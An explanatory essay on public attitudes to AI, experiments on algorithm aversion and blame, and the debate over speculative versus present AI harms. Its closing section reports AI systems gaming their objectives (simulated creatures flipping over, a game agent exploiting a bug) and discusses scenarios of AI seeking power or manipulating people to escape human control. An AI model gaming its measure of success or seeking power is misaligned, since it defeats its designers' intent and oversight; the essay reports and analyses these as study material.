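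By 2026 many respondents could judge AI from experience. In a Eurobarometer conducted in February and March of that year, about 40% of people said they used generative AI, which produces text or images, at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. Concern about privacy or data protection was a barrier to greater use for 39%. The share who thought the EU protected their digital rights well rose to 51%, from 44% a year earlier. Privacy was also near the top of Zhang and Dafoe's list in 2018, but we cannot tell from the two figures whether concern has grown, because the earlier one came from forecasts about the country and the later one from people's reasons for not using generative AI more often.

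## Experiments on how people react

A poll can show that people distrust a parole score, but not what made them distrust it. Someone who disliked the score after reading about COMPAS may already have been suspicious of computers. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant sees, so that a large difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to what they saw.

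Researchers have used experiments to test whether people lose trust in a program after seeing its mistakes, whether they judge harm caused by a machine the same way as the same harm caused by a person, and whether news stories change what people fear. Most of these experiments date from the 2010s, but the one that tests the distraction claim most directly is more recent.

### Losing faith in a forecast

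Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the reluctance to rely on a program, even one that outperforms people. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class, from details such as test scores and work experience. The researchers had also built a statistical model that used the same details.

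Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Others made 15 predictions of their own, or saw both sets of results, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more predictions would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

Among people who saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen themselves do worse. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

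The effect appeared again when 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. It also appeared in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, that involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model in the first experiment, but only 0.12 to 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's errors were half the size of people's. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

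"Aversion" is also a slightly misleading name, because people began by trusting the model too much. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. Those who had watched it expected 15, which was a sensible correction. People lowered their estimates of their own performance just as sharply, from 17 states to 8 (the true figure was 2). Their mistake was in how they bet. People who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states right as they would, but were less willing to bet on it than people who had seen neither.

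In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation. The result seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments, but the two findings fit together fairly well. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also trusted it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers as the 2015 experiments, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

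People's reactions also depend on what the algorithm is used for. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that over a billion people navigate with Google Maps, yet people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. Wrong turns are frequent and easy to notice, so seeing an algorithm make mistakes cannot be enough by itself to drive people away.

These experiments have a more serious weakness as evidence about the disputes of the late 2010s. The participants were choosing a tool for themselves, with a few dollars at stake, whereas a defendant in Broward County could not choose between COMPAS and another forecaster. Losing trust in a program is also a mistake only if the program is better than the alternative. Programs usually are better in forecasting research, and in a review of 136 studies cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, they outperformed human judges by about 10%. But people recruited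 online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, so a voter who turned against risk scores after reading about their errors was not necessarily making the laboratory participants' mistake.

### Anger at a program and anger at a person

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based an experiment on the story of Amazon's hiring tool. They told 770 Americans about an invented company that hired almost no women because its application screener gave women fewer stars than men. About half read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and the rest read that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the person and 61 for the algorithm.

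Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Here d was 0.42. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had read about the human screener would be the more outraged about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Bigman and colleagues repeated the comparison with other groups of participants and other kinds of discrimination:

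| Discrimination by | Participants | Number | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | General sample | 122 | 0.80 |
| Sex | Norwegian technology workers | 155 | 0.34 |
| Race | General sample | 240 | 0.39 |
| Age | General sample | 241 | 0.34 |
| Sex | General sample | 241 | 0.46 |
| Sex | Americans recruited online | 770 | 0.42 |
| Sex | Britons chosen to resemble the population | 1,503 | 0.26 |

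In every experiment, people were less outraged at the algorithm than at the human. The effect was smallest in the largest and most representative sample, and largest in the smallest sample. The British figure is the best guide to the general public. If one person read the human version and another read the algorithm version, the reader of the human version would be more outraged about 57% of the time. The main American result appeared only after the researchers enlarged their sample. The first 240 recruits showed no statistically significant gap in outrage, so the researchers announced that they would add more and continued to about 800.

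Among the Norwegian technology workers, the gap was wider for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance about computers does not seem to explain it.

Bigman and colleagues think that people are angriest when they see prejudice behind an act, and that they see less of it in a program. To test this, they told some participants who had written the algorithm. When the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7, the same as for a human screener. It averaged only 5.0 when they worked for a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally, although the discrimination was identical. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the first company, but the result fits Pew's finding that most Americans thought programs would always reflect their designers' biases.

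If people react to real news the same way, they would react most mildly to failures in which no one is obviously bigoted. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited was such a case, since its developers had only chosen spending as a proxy for illness.

This explanation is uncertain, however. In a 2022 conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson report four experiments with 1,252 people. Participants saw an algorithm as *more* motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Bigman also co-authored the opposite finding. Small changes in how a story describes the program may reverse people's view of its motives.

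The milder reaction to the program did not clearly benefit the company that used it. In another experiment, 458 people rated their outrage at a company before and after learning that its applicant screener had marked women down. Beforehand, outrage averaged 24 out of 100 if the screener was an algorithm and 11 if it was a person. Afterward, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible, but people had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. In a later experiment, however, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee.

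The researchers presented an early version of this work at a conference in 2019 and ran several of the main experiments later, so the results span the end of the decade. All the experiments use short invented stories in which readers are told that discrimination took place, and the harm is the same size whether a person or an algorithm causes it. In real life a program may screen far more people than one recruiter can, and the greater damage could easily outweigh a modest difference in anger. Participants in the main experiment were also angry at the algorithm, which scored 61 out of 100 for anger.

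### Who gets the blame for a crash

After the Tesla crash in Florida and the Uber crash in Arizona, investigators blamed both a machine's design and an inattentive person. Awad and Levine (2020) studied how ordinary people divide blame in such cases. In their main scenario, one driver heads towards a pedestrian, a second driver whose job is to step in does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. The researchers varied which driver was a person and which a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

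An earlier draft, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average scores for the first experiment. When a machine was driving and a person was supervising, as with Autopilot, the person scored 73 and the machine 57. When a person was driving and a machine was on standby, the person scored 78 and the machine 53. When machines filled both roles, each scored about 68. People therefore blamed a machine less for the same failure when a human could also be blamed. When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the other would have avoided, that driver scored between 81 and 87, whether human or machine.

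The published article reports five experiments. The last column of this table shows how many more points the human received than the machine when both failed, adjusted for which of them had the last chance to act.

| How participants learned of the crash | Number | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Short description, September 2017 | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short description, May 2017 | 382 | 17.5 |
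| Short description, with a choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine describe the last experiment as a replication, and the human did again receive more blame, but by only 2.6 points out of 100. In the fourth experiment, which used the same kind of article, the difference was 10.7 points. The gap between the two results is too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the national sample reacted differently from the people in the earlier experiment.

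Awad and Levine warned, based on their results, that juries would be lenient toward carmakers whenever a driver had also made a mistake, and that federal safety rules might be needed to make up for it. The 17-point gap would support that warning, but the 2.6-point gap barely does. In the Miami case of August 2025, the jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, though this is only one verdict, and the jurors had heard far more than a paragraph of evidence.

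Awad and Levine also saw their result in press coverage. After Joshua Brown's death, reporters repeated a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which later reporting found no evidence. The rumour was unfair to Brown, but psychology alone doesn't explain why he was partly blamed, since the NTSB also found that he had relied too much on Autopilot.

In other circumstances, people blame machines more than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found this across a range of driving situations, and found that people blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complicated ones. The presence of a second driver may explain part of the difference. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 76, while a machine that shared control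 with a person scored 49 or 60, depending on its role. A driverless-taxi company like Waymo should not expect the leniency that people showed towards a machine with a human partner.

### What a news story changes

*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, tested whether an article's framing affects readers' feelings about AI. In March 2018, 176 students each read one of four versions of a New York Times article on software that recognises emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. A third contained both, and the fourth had only the neutral introduction.

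The articles made almost no measurable difference. Students who read about the dangers were no more worried or afraid than the others, and no more likely to consider AI unsafe. In the one significant result, the version with both benefits and dangers left readers more hopeful and enthusiastic than would be expected from the effects of each alone. Obozintsev suggests that this article seemed more credible because it acknowledged fears that readers already had. A simpler explanation is chance, since the thesis reports more than 30 statistical tests, and about one in 20 will come out significant even when there is no real effect.

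The lack of other effects is not strong evidence that frames don't matter. With about 44 students in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the British difference in outrage. Obozintsev did not check whether the students had read the article, and admits that mood-tracking software may have been too tame a subject.

When Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI, most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Students who had just read about insurers and employers misusing a narrow system still thought of films. The students were American undergraduates, mostly white women, so they don't represent the public of 2018. But their answers show that one article about a present-day product may do little to replace a picture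 of AI that people have had since childhood.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a much larger study to test the distraction claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about dangers that included catastrophes and present harms such as bias and misinformation.

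Headlines about catastrophes such as extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as biased algorithms. People were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with, so there was plenty of room for that concern to fall, and an experiment with thousands of participants should have had a good chance of detecting a drop.

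The main limit of the experiments is that they measure concern, which is not scarce in the way that time and money are. A reader can give the highest rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, makes a similar distinction. It says they count against distraction in individual readers but leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The critics' complaint was often about these institutions. For example, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists hype and investment among the effects that the distraction claim attributes to talk of extinction, and a questionnaire given to newspaper readers could not measure either.

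The participants also differed from the public Kate Crawford was addressing in 2016. By the time Hoes and Gilardi published, readers had seen years of reports about biased software and false information, and many had used a chatbot. Their concern about present-day harms may have been too well established for a few headlines to weaken. In 2016 far fewer people had heard of a biased risk score, so a frightening story about superintelligence might have influenced them more. Nobody ran the experiment then, so Hoes and Gilardi's result can only suggest what would have happened.

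### One article and years of articles

The Delaware study and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compare groups of people who have just read different things. Hardly anyone in these groups can have been new to the subject. Even the Delaware students who read the neutral introduction had grown up with the same films as everyone else. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more story on people who have already seen many, which may be very small even if coverage as a whole has had a large effect.

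Suppose an article about killer robots raises a reader's fear of AI by half a point on a 100-point scale. An experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss that. If the effect lasted, forty such articles over several years would add 20 points, enough to change the results of a national poll, but if it wore off by the next morning, they would add almost nothing. Questioning readers a few minutes after they finish does not show whether the effect will last. An effect that an experiment does find may therefore matter less than it first appears to, because some of it may be gone within a week.

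Experimenters also choose what people read. Outside the laboratory, someone already anxious about robots may click on every story about them, and someone refused a loan may look for stories about credit scores. Friends, politicians and later events then reinforce only some stories. Awad and Levine noted that opinion pieces and community leaders would help shape the public's reaction to real crashes, and that vivid details can sway people in ways a bare description does not.

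The algorithm-aversion experiments came closer to real experience, because participants watched a model miss its target 10 or 15 times and had money at stake on the next prediction. But a session in the first experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. To measure the effect of years of coverage, researchers would have to follow the same people over a long period, record what they read, and ideally vary part of it at random. None of the late-2010s experiments described here did this, so they cannot show how much the decade's reports of crashes, biased scores and future superintelligence changed what the public feared.

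## Whether speculative dangers draw attention from present harms

People who argued about whether biased scores or superintelligence deserved priority often disagreed partly because they meant different things by "risk". The rest of their disagreement was about how much attention there is to share, how likely a catastrophe is, and who gets to set priorities.

### What counts as a risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, or its probability. It can also be the expected loss, which is the event's probability multiplied by its severity. That became the standard technical meaning in many fields after an American study of nuclear reactor safety used it in 1975. Finally, decision theorists speak of "risk" when they know the probabilities and "uncertainty"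 when they don't.

Three looser usages caused most of the confusion about AI, and a biased risk score like COMPAS shows how they differ.

Many lawyers use "risk" only for losses that may still come. Kaminski (2023) writes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that harm is typically "vested", meaning that it has already happened, while risk concerns the future. A man who stayed in jail last year because of a mistaken score has suffered harm, and the risk is that the same thing will happen to someone else next year. It can be almost certain that someone in a group will be harmed, even if nobody can predict who. At the error rate ProPublica found, COMPAS would wrongly flag about 45 of the next 100 Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend.

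Other people count only large-scale harms as AI risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Catastrophic Conception and find that many researchers and organisations define AI safety this way. Under this definition, a biased bail score is not an AI risk, even if many counties buy it, because it does not threaten civilisation.

In its broadest usage, "AI safety" covers any harm that a system makes likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a definition of this kind, which includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether it concerns the COMPAS risk score or runaway machines. They defend it on practical grounds, because the boundaries of a field affect who gets money and whom politicians consult. But even this definition leaves out some complaints about the score. Compensating a man who stayed in jail because of his score would be a matter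 of justice rather than harm reduction, and a defendant may feel entitled to know how a court reached its decision even if knowing would change nothing.

Kaminski warns that calling a harm a risk also affects how officials respond. People accept risks for benefits, so officials who think of a biased score as a risk will tend to fix it and keep using it without asking whether the court needs a score. They also add up gains and losses across the population, so a grave harm to a few people can count for less than a small convenience to many.

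Someone who cares only about scale can therefore say that bias is not an AI risk without denying that it hurts people. A critic who says extinction is not a real risk because it has never happened uses "risk" in a way that would exclude everything lawyers call a risk.

### The case for putting present harms first

The distraction claim has three premises, though critics in the 2010s seldom stated all of them. The first is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited. The second is that talk of speculative dangers takes some of these away from present harms. The third is that present harms are better established, so they should come first.

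The most quoted line came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who said in a February 2015 interview (now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*) that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He granted that Martian overpopulation might one day kill people and that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not yet know how to work productively on either problem. His argument is about whether the work would be useful and does not depend on talk of evil AI doing any damage.

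Two years later, the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng's stronger claim that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the much more serious problem of job displacement.

The Mars comparison depends on how far off human-level AI is. When the interviewer asked about machines 40 years ahead, Ng said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and he gave no date. He noted as evidence that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Such programs have since become much better. The two forecasts Grace and colleagues obtained from researchers in 2023 were decades apart, but both had even odds of machines outdoing people within a century.

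Ryan Calo, who had written the *Nature* comment with Kate Crawford, addressed policymakers directly. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, went through problems such as privacy and lost jobs before asking whether all this was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He thought not, because he saw no threat to humanity in the foreseeable future, and he considered three ways in which he might be wrong:

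- A machine might decide to kill everyone. Calo found next to no support for this in computer science.
- A machine might destroy the world while pursuing an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. He doubted that a system could be primitive enough to fixate on paperclips and also advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.
- A malicious person might use AI to attack society. This worried him more, but he saw only a narrow path from such an attack to extinction.

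Calo thought the strongest argument against dwelling on speculative dangers was that doing so could distract policymakers from AI's current social effects and discourage investment in research on them. He called this outcome an "AI Policy Winter", a name he borrowed from the information scientist Solon Barocas. It plays on "AI winter", the term for periods when funding for AI research dried up.

He said this could happen but gave no example of a hearing or a grant that had gone to the wrong subject. He also conceded that even a remote chance of extinction would deserve some attention. That puts him closer to his moderate opponents than the Titanic comparison suggests, since they were arguing only about how much attention to give the subject.

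The most famous quarrel about AI in this period was mostly about speculative dangers rather than present harms. In July 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, "because it seems so ethereal" (ITPro, *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*).

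Zuckerberg worried that alarm would deprive people of AI's benefits, not that it would distract them from present harms. Silicon Republic's *AI bunfight erupts* quotes him as saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Neither he nor Musk mentioned anyone whom AI had already hurt in their remarks in this exchange, although Joshua Brown had died using Tesla's Autopilot the year before. Pedro Domingos came closer to the critics' position when he told Wired that he and others had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers", apparently without success.

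### Whether attention is fixed

Few people dispute that attention is limited. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote in the magazine Noema in 2023 that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics cannot study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. A subject that becomes a "global priority" must therefore displace something else.

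The usual reply is that total attention to AI harms can grow, because a person who starts reading about AI out of fear of extinction may go on to read about bias. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Future of Life Institute, cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that Google searches on AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

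This evidence counts against the idea that each new worry replaces an old one. But it doesn't rule out distraction, because nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received if people hadn't worried about speculative dangers. Suppose that annual funding for work on present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million, while funding for work on all AI dangers rises from $20 million to $100 million. The share going to present harms falls from 50% to 15%. Without the speculative worries, work on present harms might have received $30 million, or it might have stayed at $10 million because fewer donors would have taken an interest in AI.

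Hoes and Gilardi's experiments avoid this problem only for individual readers, so the argument that speculative dangers distract from present harms now rests mainly on claims about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

Conflicts are easier to identify when speculative dangers and present harms call for different rules. Richards and colleagues gave the example of restricting the public release of AI models. This makes sense as a way to stop an uncontrollable AI from emerging, but it could also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on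 law and security, argue that many rules against short-term harms are necessary first steps towards regulating advanced systems, and conclude that "we do not need to choose." Their argument is convincing only for rules that serve both purposes.

### A small chance of a vast loss

Present harms are better established than extinction, which nobody has observed, but a less certain harm can matter more if it is large enough. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made this argument using the example of home insurance, and Seth Baum used asteroids. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

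Suppose that faulty medical software is certain to kill 10,000 people over the next ten years. Suppose also that there is one chance in 100,000 that AI will kill all eight billion people in the same period. The expected number of deaths from each is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

software: 1 × 10,000 = 10,000

catastrophe: 1/100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000

By this measure the catastrophe is eight times as bad as the software, although it will almost certainly not happen. The two would be equally bad if the catastrophe's probability were one in 800,000. At one in ten million, its expected deaths fall to 800 and the software is worse.

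Price suggested about one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the tolerable risk from a technology that might end the species. He based the figure on air travel, where there are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. The comparison is loose because nothing in AI corresponds to a flight, and a one-in-ten-million chance per year is a very different standard from the same chance for every new model.

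The calculation also measures the size of a problem, not the value of working on it. If $1 million spent on the medical software would save 5,000 lives, that would be a better use of the money than cutting the probability of catastrophe by a hundredth, which would save 800 expected lives. If the same sum could cut the probability by a tenth, it would save 8,000 expected lives, and reducing the risk would be the better choice. In his remark about Mars, Ng doubted that anyone yet knew how to reduce the danger at all.

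Critics object that nobody has a probability to use in the calculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Richards and colleagues compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss, which would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. They wrote that anyone who really accepted such reasoning about AI should want to stop all AI research at once, and that most AI researchers do not.

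The comparison with Pascal applies only to people who treat extinction as infinitely bad. In the example above, the loss is eight billion lives, so a low enough probability reverses the answer. The lack of data is a more serious problem. Price replied that NASA had no large trials to rely on either when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died.

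The Challenger case supports Price's advice to listen to experts, but it also shows how unreliable risk estimates can be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The same disagreement about AI would mean between 80,000 and 80 million expected deaths. The engineers who gave the warning had also designed the seals and identified the problem six months earlier. Nobody has comparable experience with AGI, and leading AI researchers disagree about the danger.

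Price argued that the burden of proof should nevertheless fall on people who dismiss the risk of a catastrophe, much as an emergency room treats many healthy people to avoid missing one heart attack. This is sensible when a false alarm does little harm. But people who make the distraction claim say that alarm about extinction does considerable damage, because it draws attention away from present harms. Price's rule cannot settle the matter without an estimate of that damage.

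In another reply, a second Lawfare article recommends a "maximin" approach to avoid relying on exact probabilities. Officials would choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The article applies this approach to technologies that carry a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but deciding whether a risk is nontrivial still requires at least a rough idea of its probability.

### How long preparation takes

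Some people would act early even if the danger is distant. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that machines could broadly surpass human abilities in five to 20 years. They argued that 20 years is little time to build global institutions, and that governments already plan that far ahead for climate change. If a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate, a government that waits ten years for better evidence will be too late for a danger 20 years away, but will lose almost nothing if the danger is 200 years away.

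Richards and colleagues expected plenty of warning before an AI could survive without humanity. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would first need automated mines, power stations and factories, and each step towards building them would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues answered that a superintelligence might get what it needed by manipulating people. Neither side can test its assumption on an existing machine. A warning is useful only to a government that has some plan for responding, which is a reason to do at least the cheap preparation early.

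### Who sets the priorities

Many critics distrusted both the calculations and the people doing them. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected the complaints of both camps. One, which Crawford had raised in 2016, was that the people most worried about extinction were mostly affluent white men. Critics added that such people were unlikely to be harmed by AI unless everyone else was too. People wrongly denied bail or benefits seldom decide what a research foundation funds. Kaminski adds that those who want a say in how officials manage a risk usually have to organise, which often takes substantial resources.

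People's backgrounds can affect their priorities, which depend on values as well as probabilities. Bristow and colleagues found that people worried about extinction tended to add up benefits across everyone, including future generations, while critics of present harms gave extra weight to people who were already badly off. Someone with the second set of values could prioritise the biased bail score even after accepting every number in the calculation. But holding those values does not automatically mean putting present harms first, because a catastrophe would kill disadvantaged people too.

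### The dispute returns in 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already causing. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

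*Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo's comment seven years earlier, responded with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that doomsday talk encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, called such talk a diversion by people who were investing in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

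In 2017, Calo could write that warnings came almost exclusively from people with no experience in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. In 2023, the signatories of such warnings included some of the field's leading scientists, and also executives of the companies building the systems. Critics therefore accused them less of ignorance and more of self-interest. In a later opinion piece for the magazine Undark, Calo and his co-authors wrote that pretending AI threatened human existence raised the status of the people closest to it and suggested easier rules for them.

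Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They called the choice between present harms and extinction a false dichotomy, partly because they thought both had the same causes. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both. That is plausible, but companies can still take advantage of a fear they did not create.

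Richards and colleagues opposed the statement because it ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on extinction to stop. Bristow and colleagues found that critics of present harms and people worried about extinction supported many of the same policies, and that both distrusted technology companies. They thought the two camps quarreled partly because they disagreed about how likely an uncontrollable AI was. They also recorded resentment on both sides. Some of the critics had lost work for speaking out, and some of those worried about extinction were tired of hearing their concerns dismissed as a religion or a fetish.

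### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Governments emphasised safety at international AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. Brookings welcomed this for the time being and recommended spending most effort on more urgent dangers, but said protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level intelligence. The shift would support the claim that speculative dangers distract from present harms only if present harms received more attention as a result, and governments might instead have turned to promoting their own AI industries.

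Swoboda and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that the distraction claim was "largely unsupported", but allowed that some distraction was possible. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophe to work together more and to advise politicians jointly.

Other writers still put present harms first. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that in 60 years nobody has observed machines that repeatedly improve themselves or strategically work against their makers, whereas job losses and concentrated power are already here. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, a founder of the AI Now Institute, who said in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for nearly all of that time no machine was capable enough to do either thing, and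 by 2026 AI was doing part of the research to build its successors.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful sceptical case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that power would help a machine achieve many different goals, but denies that this shows a machine would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In his view, the leading arguments for catastrophe have not shown that advanced AI would lack such restraint. He supports this partly by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical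 question is weak evidence of how a more powerful system would act.

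## Whether present failures foreshadow later ones

Some writers thought that biased scores and runaway machines were the same problem at different scales. In their view, a hospital program that predicts spending when doctors want it to identify illness was an early, small case of what could go wrong with AGI. If they were right, well-documented failures of narrow AI would also be evidence about the speculative dangers of AGI.

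### A fault that grows with ability

The best-known popular version of this argument is Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), published in Vox. Piper started with familiar failures, such as biased reoffending scores and websites that profit by addicting their users. Rosie Campbell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, saw these as examples, "writ small", of what experts feared from general AI.

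In this argument, designers give a system a measure to maximise, but the measure leaves out something people care about. A more capable system finds more ways to raise the measure, including some that sacrifice what the designers left out. As Piper pointed out, none of this requires a machine that hates people or wants revenge.

She took several examples from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and measured how high their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over. In another, a program playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge found a bug that made a key reappear and used it to get a higher score.

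The argument that present failures foreshadow later ones depends mostly on the claim that greater ability makes things worse. Suppose a company wants people to enjoy its videos but can measure only how long they watch. One video holds viewers for 10 minutes and pleases them, and another holds them for 20 minutes and pleases them more. A third keeps them up for three hours, and they regret it in the morning. A weak program that has found only the first two will recommend the 20-minute video, and everyone will be satisfied. A stronger program will find the third and recommend it. Watch time was the wrong measure from the start, but nobody could have learned this from the weak program's results.

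The example also shows that the damage need not grow as programs get stronger. If the video that people watched longest were also the one they enjoyed most, a stronger program would do more good. The outcome depends on the options that the weaker program could not reach, which are hard to study in advance.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research paper that Piper quoted, suggests that a program may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its measure of success dangerously, which may be why researchers had paid the problem so little attention. This is reasonable, but it also means that the shortage of serious cases in 2016 could not count against the theory.

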